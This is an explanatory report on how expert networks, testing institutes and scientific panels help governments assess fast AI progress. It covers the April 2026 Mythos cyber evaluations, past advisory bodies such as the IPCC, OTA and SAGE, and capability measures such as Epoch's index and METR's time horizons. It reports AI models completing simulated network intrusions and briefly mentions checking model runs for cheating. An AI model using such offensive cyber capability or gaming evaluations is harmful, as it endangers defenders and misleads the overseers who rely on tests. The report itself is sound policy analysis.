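# Expert networks that help governments track and respond to fast AI progress

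## What expert networks do for governments, and why fast AI progress strains them

An expert network is a standing group of people and institutes outside the ordinary civil service that a government can call on for technical knowledge. For artificial intelligence, these networks include state-backed testing institutes, scientific panels, and researchers at universities, non-profits and AI companies. They tell officials what new systems can do, how much that matters and how soon action is needed. Most bodies that work only on AI are new. The United Kingdom set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025.

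In April 2026 several governments needed to assess one new AI model within days. On Tuesday 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time). Anthropic kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks that Friday.

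British ministers had an assessment from outside the company by 15 April, eight days after the announcement. The AI Security Institute had run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had completed any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated corporate network, with a 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter to business leaders, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis passed on the finding and asked every company to tighten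 its defences.

Eight days is fast for a government. That speed was possible largely because the institute had been building increasingly difficult cyber tests since 2023 and didn't have to design one that week.

### Four jobs, and how each can fail

Somebody has to notice a development, judge what it means, report that judgement to someone with authority, and start a response. One organisation may do several of these jobs, but doing one well doesn't guarantee that it will do the next one well.

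The April model was easy to notice because Anthropic announced it and had talked to US officials beforehand. Developments that nobody announces are harder to notice. The America First Policy Institute argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Washington missed trends such as AI's rising demand for energy, which a small team of informed analysts could have predicted years ahead. The institute is a think tank arguing with hindsight for more government foresight staff, so its claim deserves some skepticism. Still, a government could plausibly miss such trends, because if watching a trend is nobody's job, the first person to notice it may have no reason to tell anyone.

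Experts can overestimate or underestimate a model from its test results. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm, and its staff wrote that they could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerned industrial control systems. The staff cautioned against reading much into that failure, since the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts. They were right to caution against taking the April result as reassurance about power stations. About a month later, on 13 May, the institute reported that a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

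Some sceptics argued that the alarm was overdone. Epoch AI reports in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that they pointed to GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it launched. This is a fair objection to the more alarmist predictions. It is a weaker argument that the capability never existed, since attackers need time to adopt a tool and defenders had been warning each other for weeks.

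A sound judgement may then reach the wrong people, or reach the right people in altered form. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in late April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access to Mythos Preview, while the National Security Agency was using it and a Commerce Department testing centre reportedly was too. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but a briefing is a poor substitute for testing the model on the systems that need protecting. By June, federal technology leaders were privately complaining that the White House's cyber office had not properly briefed them on using the model, according to Defense One (2026).

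In Britain, two groups of companies received warnings of different strength based on the same tests. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, told operators of essential services that the institute had found it "incrementally more capable", though Ofcom also called the result a clear escalation. The institute's own published phrase was "a step up".

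A response requires someone with both the authority to act and something useful to do. In their letter, the ministers asked boards to discuss cyber risk, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for a free warning service. These were standard precautions against ordinary attacks, and they were voluntary, which was probably sensible. A government that has to design its remedy after the warning arrives will lose more time than it saved by testing quickly. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) therefore want officials to write contingency plans for AI risks in advance, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

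### Three obstacles particular to AI

Companies hold the best evidence. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Even Britain's institute cannot legally force a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

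A government that hosts no frontier developer may need permission from both the company and the company's own government to get access to a new model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The institute regained access after 17 days. Around the end of May 2026, Anthropic told the European Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency could have access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the agency still lacked effective access, following a US export ban, as MLex reported in *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over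 Claude Mythos access* (2026).

Most of the specialists work outside government too, many of them for the firms whose products need judging. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an IAPS study of how Washington could mobilise technical talent in a crisis, found capable federal teams that were often small and overextended. Officials can bring in outsiders, but slow hiring, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules get in the way. The conflict-of-interest rules serve a purpose, because somebody who helped build a model knows where to look for its weaknesses but may also own shares in the company. Any recruitment policy therefore gives up either some of this knowledge or some independence. Britain's institute has at least shown that a government can attract strong technical staff while paying less than industry.

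AI capabilities are also advancing quickly. Two years before the Mythos tests, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. New abilities also soon spread beyond a few careful developers. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download, perform on cyber tasks about as well as the closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. That gap is roughly the time a government has to make repairs, because no developer can withdraw a capability once it is in a downloadable model.

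### The evidence dilemma

These obstacles worsen what the UN panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which a government can either act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that legal scholars have long discussed a related "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than law can adapt.

Egan and colleagues argue that governments should act early because effective protections take time to develop. A government that waits until a threat is obvious will finish its protections after the damage is done. They also argue, to people who care mainly about innovation, that a disaster could turn the public against the whole technology, as they say Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

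The same authors take the case for waiting seriously. Early rules will mostly rest on projections, which can be wrong. Blunt restrictions could hold back useful systems and weaken the country that imposes them, all to prevent a danger that never arrives. False alarms also hurt the experts, because officials who have acted on one will be slower to respond to the next warning.

Much of this disagreement depends on the downsides of the proposed action and whether a government can undo it. Telling companies to install security updates is good advice even if every sceptic about Mythos is right. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for roughly this kind of measure, one a government would not much regret if its forecast proved wrong. Winter and Bullock want governments to make radical efforts to keep their future options open. Both approaches reduce the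 dilemma but don't remove it. Blocking a model's release, for example, has large downsides if the danger is imaginary and may be useless a few months late, so somebody has to decide on the evidence available. An expert network can help by providing that evidence sooner.

### What a delay costs

Response lag is the time between when an event becomes known and when a body makes a finding on it or a government acts on it. How much a lag matters depends on how far the technology moves in the meantime.

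The UN panel's preliminary report cites "one study" in which the length of the jobs that the best AI systems could finish doubled every four to seven months, though only for "certain software tasks". Length here means roughly how long the task would take a person. If the length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a delay of t months.

Over a 12-month reporting cycle, the length of task that frontier systems can manage grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months (2^(12/7)), and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four (2^(12/4)). Over two months it grows by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. If an annual report correctly puts the frontier at two-hour tasks, a minister who opens it a year later is dealing with systems that can manage tasks of between six and a half hours and two full working days. The actual delay is longer than a year, because authors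 have to stop collecting evidence before they publish. If they stop two months before, their report is 14 months behind by the time its successor appears, and the factor becomes 4 to 11. In the eight days that Britain took in April, task length would grow by less than 5% even at the faster rate.

This calculation is useful for comparing institutions but is a bad forecast of danger, partly because people keep applying the trend to more than the tasks it describes. Reuters, in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), described it as a doubling of "task complexity". Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that frontier "capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously, without saying what the institute had measured. The forecast is also poor because software is one of the things AI does best. A separate international safety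 report in February 2026 called AI's abilities "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and poor in others, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

Task length also doesn't show how often a model succeeds or how much somebody spent on the attempt. A success rate of three in ten is enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but far too low for a hospital. In the Mythos tests, performance was still rising when the institute reached its computing limit, so a tester with more computing might have found the model more capable. The trend also doesn't measure who can obtain a system or how good the defences are, and its rate may change, as the ministers' own figures suggest.

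### How the bodies differ

A body's speed and influence depend on a few design choices. The most basic is whether it gives advice or has binding power. An advisory body is a formally appointed group whose advice the government is free to reject. The UN panel is one, and UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. The power to obtain evidence is separate from the power to make the final decision. An advisory institute with a legal right to test every new model could learn a great deal without being able to order anyone to act, while a regulator with strong powers over companies may have no way to examine their models.

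Findings can be public or confidential. The British institute published its Mythos results, so businesses could prepare and outsiders could dispute the method. Bessent and Powell met the bankers in private, and the meeting went unreported for three days. Confidentiality lets companies share information they would never publish and keeps details of unrepaired flaws away from attackers. It also means almost nobody can check whether the advice was good.

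Some bodies are standing, and others are ad hoc groups that officials assemble for one emergency. When the Bank of England wanted to brief banks and insurers about Mythos, it already had a Cross Market Operational Resilience Group to convene, as The Next Web reported in *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. A standing group costs money in quiet years and may have the wrong specialists for the next surprise. Officials can choose the members of an ad hoc group to fit the problem, but this works only if there is time for those members to get their clearances.

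Finally, a group can seek consensus or report a range of views. The UN panel's 40 members put their names to a "broad consensus" that did not require each of them to endorse every point, and their mandate also includes documenting disagreements. A government can't easily dismiss agreement among scientists from every region as one country's opinion. But consensus takes time to reach, and the agreed text may omit a warning that a few members thought most urgent. A range of views is quicker to collect and preserves outlying opinions, but a minister with little technical training must then decide which expert to believe.

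## Before 2023: science panels, emergency advisers and the first AI councils

Long before they needed advice on AI, governments had to choose between standing and temporary advisory bodies, and between one agreed view and a range of opinions. The long records of these bodies show that slow experts are only part of the problem.

### The climate panel

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The panel assesses published research but does none of its own.

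Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether they want the report and set its scope, budget and schedule. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses from the nominees and may add other experts. It aims for a mix of views, regions and previous experience.

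The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it. Governments and experts then get at least eight more weeks to comment on a second draft. The authors must describe rival views that have serious scientific support, and they use a fixed vocabulary to show how strong the evidence is and how closely published findings agree.

Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until the participating countries agree on the wording. The authors take part to ensure that no change contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments don't negotiate the wording of the chapters. They only "accept" them, meaning they agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view (IPCC, 2024).

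The main advantage of having governments approve a summary line by line is that they can't easily disown it later. The drawback is that delegates with an interest in the outcome can bargain over the only part most ministers will read. Approval has also grown harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

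The full cycle, which produces several reports, takes six to seven years, but little of that is spent on approval. The rules allow five to seven working days to approve the synthesis report, which draws the cycle together. The two rounds of review for a main report usually take about sixteen weeks in total. Most of the remaining time presumably goes on planning, choosing authors and writing, so an AI panel that copied everything except the line-by-line approval would still be slow.

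If the length of software tasks AI can finish doubles every seven months, the slower of the two rates given earlier, it grows about 1,250-fold in six years (2^(72/7)). The trend can't be extrapolated that far with confidence, but an AI assessment on the climate schedule would mostly describe systems people had stopped using. The UN's AI panel reports every year instead.

The IPCC has a faster format, the technical paper, but it still requires two review periods of at least four weeks each. It can draw only on the evidence behind the panel's existing reports, so it can't cover more recent discoveries.

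### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because many members felt they were losing arguments to the president's experts. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies, which supplied most of the expert testimony on their own proposals. The office was supposed to give Congress early indications of a technology's possible benefits and harms.

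Congress put the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, to stop either party from capturing it. The chair alternated between the two chambers, and the board appointed the director. A study could start only at the request of a committee chair, the board itself, or the director after consulting the board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and executive agencies had to give OTA information on request.

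A full OTA assessment took one to two years. Staff first checked that they had the resources and that Congress had broad, bipartisan interest, and the board decided whether to go ahead. Staff and contractors then did the research, while an advisory panel of experts and interested parties met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. After an outside review, the board authorised release, and the report went to the committee and then to the public. OTA had a staff of about 200 and drew on nearly 5,000 outside panellists and workshop participants a year, according to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*.

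OTA looked for panel members who disagreed with each other and did not ask them to reach agreement. Its staff kept responsibility for the conclusions. Its reports set out options and their likely effects without recommending one, which suited legislators who wanted to make up their own minds.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, amid a wider drive to shrink government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, praised OTA's staff but said that other congressional agencies and the National Academies could do the same work. Critics also called the office slow. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, later recalled reports that arrived "well after the decisions had been made". Others thought it was biased, especially in its study of Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. The conservative Heritage Foundation accused OTA staff of putting the political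 goal of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis.

The complaint about speed is the best supported. Each Congress lasts two years, so a two-year study could easily finish after the Congress that requested it had ended. Bias is harder to judge. The director chose three analysts to review the missile study and they commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Heritage worried most about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, which suggests that the bipartisan board gave some protection against bias when staff involved it.

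The argument about duplication has not held up well. Congress eventually turned to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA had produced about 750 publications in a little over two decades, though many were background papers and other shorter pieces.

OTA's fate also shows that a balanced board does little to protect a body when political control changes. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, and the office lost its funding in the first year after they lost their majority. Congress never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out.

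### Britain's emergency scientists

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. When a crisis begins, the British government's chief scientific adviser brings together experts who seem suited to it. For Covid-19, Patrick Vallance held the first meeting on 22 January 2020, about a week before Britain confirmed its first cases. SAGE met 105 times over the next two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

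Hallett (2025), the chair of the official Covid-19 inquiry, thought in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that the mechanism had worked well and needed no fundamental change. SAGE issued its advice as minutes that stated a consensus. A scientist who co-led its modelling group estimated that reaching consensus delayed the advice by "at most two calendar days", and Hallett judged the delay worthwhile. Consensus can evidently be quick if a small group meets often and doesn't have to satisfy governments.

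The governments it advised still acted late. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement on the findings, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. Modelling suggests that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if the first lockdown had come a week earlier, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

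One reason for the delay was that Britain tested too little for decision makers to know how far the virus had spread, and expert judgement was a poor substitute for that data. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated.

Another reason was that ministers never made their aims clear. John Edmunds, a member of the modelling group, told the inquiry that the group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because he didn't know whether such measures were politically acceptable. The scientists were fitting their work to a guess about the politics. An AI adviser could make the same mistake by assuming that no minister would ever delay a model's release.

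Officials also asked some questions that were too detailed for the available evidence, and others so vague that scientists had to spend time clarifying them. Departments sent requests straight to SAGE's subgroups, sometimes with "almost impossible timescales", as the engineer Catherine Noakes recalled. Officials began to sort and track requests properly in summer 2020. Hallett agreed with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, that a central clearing house should have done this much earlier.

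SAGE recruited quickly because Vallance and Whitty invited people they already knew of. Vallance acknowledged that this put diversity at risk. Leon Danon, another modeller, said that researchers from two London universities dominated the group and that its advice was less robust as a result. The informal approach also left gaps. For example, Wales had nobody at the meetings until 11 February because its invitation had gone to a scientific adviser whose job didn't cover health.

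But Whitty argued that if SAGE had included every possible representative, participants would have had less chance to challenge the science. Hallett proposed a standing register of willing experts, which officials would refresh through open calls. Officials would then look for experts before an emergency, an approach that would suit AI at least as well as epidemics.

SAGE became more open during the Covid-19 crisis. Before then, officials released its papers only after an emergency had ended. The *SAGE 9 minutes* (2020) appeared on 29 May, 99 days after the meeting they cover, on 20 February. By the end of April 2021 the UK government had published 684 papers and minutes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants governments to publish technical advice and minutes as early as possible, unless there is good reason not to.

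The published minutes left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought this gave ministers too narrow a set of options. Whitty pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and that officials could sit in on the meetings, but neither helped a minister who had only the minutes. SAGE sometimes stated how confident it was in a finding, and Whitty said it should have done so more thoroughly from the start.

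Ministers also said repeatedly that they were "following the science". Hallett found that this gave the false impression that they were acting on SAGE's advice alone, and some of the scientists received threats as a result.

### The first AI councils

Between 2018 and 2020, governments set up several bodies specifically for AI. Most resembled a commission of inquiry more than SAGE. They had a fixed membership, a broad question and a year or more to answer it.

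| Body | Size | Mandate | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | 15 members | Advise the president and Congress on AI for national security | Final report, March 2021 |
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI (2018–2020) | 52 members | Advise the European Commission on AI ethics and investment | *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, April 2019 |
| OECD expert group (2018–2019), then Network of Experts (from 2020) | More than 50 at first, later several hundred | Help governments agree on AI principles and apply them | Groundwork for the OECD AI Principles, May 2019 |
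| UK AI Council (2019–2023) | About 20 members | Advise the government on AI policy | *AI Roadmap*, January 2021 |
| Global Partnership on AI (from 2020) | 15 founding members, including the EU | Turn shared principles into practical projects | Working-group reports |

The American commission affected policy fastest. It published its first recommendations in March 2020, and Congress put most of them into the defence act that became law the following January. Congress passes a defence act every year, so the commission had a regular route into law, and it also drafted legislative text that members could use. But by December 2024 Congress and the executive had carried out only about a fifth of its recommendations.

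In Europe, the expert group's 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight and transparency, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them. The group also called for a ban on the mass scoring of citizens, and the Act prohibits social scoring. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in 2019 that industry pressure had removed "red lines" (uses of AI that Europe should never allow) from the guidelines.

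The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had the widest reach. It adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted principles drawn from them a month later. The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act also closely follows the OECD's.

Britain's council asked for a national AI strategy in its roadmap, and the government published one that September. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), a notice of the council's closure, credits the council with a "key role" in the strategy and in a later white paper on regulation. The notice may overstate that role, since governments tend to praise departing advisers, but the council's request and the strategy are both on record.

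The Global Partnership on AI has no well-documented effect on any law or government decision. Its groups wrote about responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work. It had expertise and the backing of many governments, but no particular decision maker was waiting for its answers.

### Why they could not test models

None of these bodies had the staff, computers and access to run its own tests on advanced models, probably because their mandates covered ethics, investment and national strategy rather than testing. The European group came closest in July 2020, when it published a checklist that organisations could use to assess their own systems.

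This was more reasonable at the time than it looks now, because most AI systems in 2018 did one job, such as reading scans or recommending videos, and a government could expect its medical or consumer regulator to check them. A model that needed testing on almost everything was hardly a practical concern until OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, just as the European group was finishing its work.

Advisory work had also long been separate from laboratory work. The law that gave OTA its power to demand documents also prohibited it from operating any laboratory, pilot plant or test facility. This ban was workable for a study of power stations, because other agencies and universities had plenty of data. It would have been a serious handicap in studying AI models, because the developers hold most of the evidence.

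The American commission had the best substitute for testing. It had received more than 200 briefings by November 2019, some of them classified. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google, and its members included senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. These commissioners could probably tell real advances from exaggerated claims. But much of the commission's knowledge came from companies that stood to gain from higher government spending on AI, and it couldn't check their claims by running the models itself.

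In 2023, as the council members' terms ended, the British government announced a wider group of advisers to work alongside a new taskforce on AI safety and research. The taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce, did hire people to test models.

### Did they miss what was coming?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 four months later. Judging by their own documents, the early councils foresaw only part of this progress.

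The charge fits the European group best. In its guidelines, the group described AI as still specific to particular domains and noted in a footnote that many people thought artificial general intelligence unrealistic, but it added that long-term concerns deserved attention because of "unknown unknowns". The OECD's 2019 definition had a similar gap. It listed an AI system's outputs as predictions, recommendations and decisions, a list that fits essay-writing systems poorly. Governments added "content" to the list in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

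The American commission did better. Its final report warned that AI would speed up and automate cyberattacks, five years before Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated cyberattack. The commission also asked the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. That request may suggest that it expected fast progress, but rivalry with China would explain it just as well.

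In its AI strategy of September 2021, on which the AI Council advised, the British government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. ChatGPT came out 14 months later, and within two years of the strategy the government had set up a taskforce to work on AI safety.

Some of the advisers recognised how important the technology could become, but they gave governments little idea of when. Their main reports contained no dated predictions of what language models would be able to do by 2022 or 2023, which also makes it impossible to score them properly. Better access to models might have helped, but some of the most useful evidence was already public. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published a paper showing that language models improved predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. A government adviser could have extrapolated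 that trend and told a minister roughly what to expect, but none of the five bodies was responsible for doing so.

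## 2021 to 2026: measuring, scanning for and forecasting AI progress

None of the early AI councils had the job of watching published trends in AI and telling ministers where they were heading. In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described that job in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) complained that convening experts, the main way governments learned about AI, was too slow and haphazard. They wanted officials to collect figures on AI continuously, as governments already did for inflation and road traffic.

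### The 2021 proposal and what became of it

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI systems already in use and track research that might lead to new ones. Their main example of a system in use was facial recognition. A US standards agency had tested more than a hundred such systems for bias in 2019, but only once, and companies update their software often. To track research, they suggested counting papers, following scores on standard tests, and estimating how much data and computing power went into each new system. If tools for attacking computers were improving faster than tools for defending them, officials could fund more defensive research before anyone was harmed.

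They listed eight pilot projects. Five years later most of them exist in some form, though often outside government.

| Proposed in 2021 | Nearest equivalent in 2026 | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare countries' AI research | OECD.AI Index, Stanford's AI Index | OECD, a university |
| Hold competitions in areas that matter for policy | AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), on finding and fixing software flaws | US defence research agency |
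| Fund better ways of assessing AI | Test development at AI safety and security institutes | Governments |
| Track AI's use for particular jobs | Usage reports such as the Anthropic Economic Index | AI companies |
| Track adoption by sector | Regular business surveys | National statistics offices |
| Record harms | AI Incident Database, OECD incidents monitor | A non-profit, OECD |
| Track who controls computing power, talent and data | Epoch AI's datasets on models and chips | A non-profit |
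| Survey whom AI datasets represent | Scattered audits | Universities |

Governments have gone further than the proposal in one respect. Whittlestone and Clark imagined officials testing what any customer could buy, and said explicitly that they weren't asking for privileged access to companies' internal work. That limit was reasonable in 2021, but in April 2026 the model that governments most urgently needed to assess wasn't on sale.

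They also predicted that if governments did nothing, new products would surprise policymakers into passing laws hurriedly, and companies would fund measurement schemes that suited themselves. The first prediction fits the months after ChatGPT's release fairly well, and the second is perhaps half right. Two of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress come from the non-profits Epoch AI and METR, which both have ties to developers. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch's index, and AI companies give METR free access to models. Neither organisation appears to be a front for commercial interests, but governments are relying on measures they don't own.

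### Capability indices

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. It stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model therefore requires a way to link old benchmarks to new ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks and a method from school examinations, where pupils may sit papers of different difficulty. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

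1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

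In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, then a record. The formula implies that a model with that score would get over 99% on ARC-AGI, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a better model. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, came out (Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6). OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, so at 14 points a year the frontier would have reached about 167 by November 2026, about 7 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score.

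It is harder to say what seven extra points mean. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units the way a thermometer does, so nobody can tell from the scores whether a given step was large or small. Epoch's index has climbed in a straight line while METR's measure has grown exponentially, though both describe much the same models. An official could honestly show a minister either chart, and the two would leave very different impressions.

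A general index is also of little use for assessing a particular danger. It can show that a model is stronger overall, but a health ministry wants to know whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Epoch has tended to test frontier models first, and its staff acknowledge that coverage of smaller models is patchier. This is a problem for governments because many open-weight models are small.

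### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than a person.

To find a model's horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The process takes one to two weeks or more per model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,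 and METR skips some models. In the summer of 2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5, the model that sceptics had cited in the argument over Claude Mythos Preview.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

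METR nearly ran out of tasks that were long enough. In January 2026, it had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In May it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

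Statisticians have questioned how to read the chart. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the effect of errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

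An error of that size would put GPT-6 Astra's true figure anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours, against an estimate of one working week. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the frontier advances by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so a government that used the chart to decide when to have a safeguard ready could be wrong by about that long. That is tolerable for planning a training programme but quite bad for deciding whether to release a model next week.

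The strongest criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. His comparison with the overall frontier in September implies real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

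Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. He also lists the objections that some internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead. Still, METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of a computer checking it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

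Which figure a government should use depends on what it is worried about. METR's 50% horizon on checkable tasks is a decent guide to cyber risk, because a break-in either succeeds or fails and an attacker can try again. For a labour ministry, the internal company figures are probably a better guide.

### Private tests and private evidence

Public benchmarks can leak into the text that companies train their models on, so a high score can partly reflect memorised answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, points to evidence of this contamination across widely used tests. It recommends tests that stay under strict access controls, get new questions every month, or generate questions when the test is run.

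Outsiders can't check secret test questions for mistakes. A company could also, in principle, keep any question that a tester sends to its servers, so METR looks for hosts that promise not to retain data. The questions also need funding. OpenAI financed FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only afterwards. Epoch withheld a smaller set from the company as a check.

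Sarma and colleagues think the indicator most relevant to a sudden jump in capabilities is how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that only the leading companies can track this well. METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic in October 2026 and reported that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could disclose this because METR had reserved the right to say when redactions affected its findings. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which makes it more unfortunate that nobody else can examine it.

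### Incident databases and open sources

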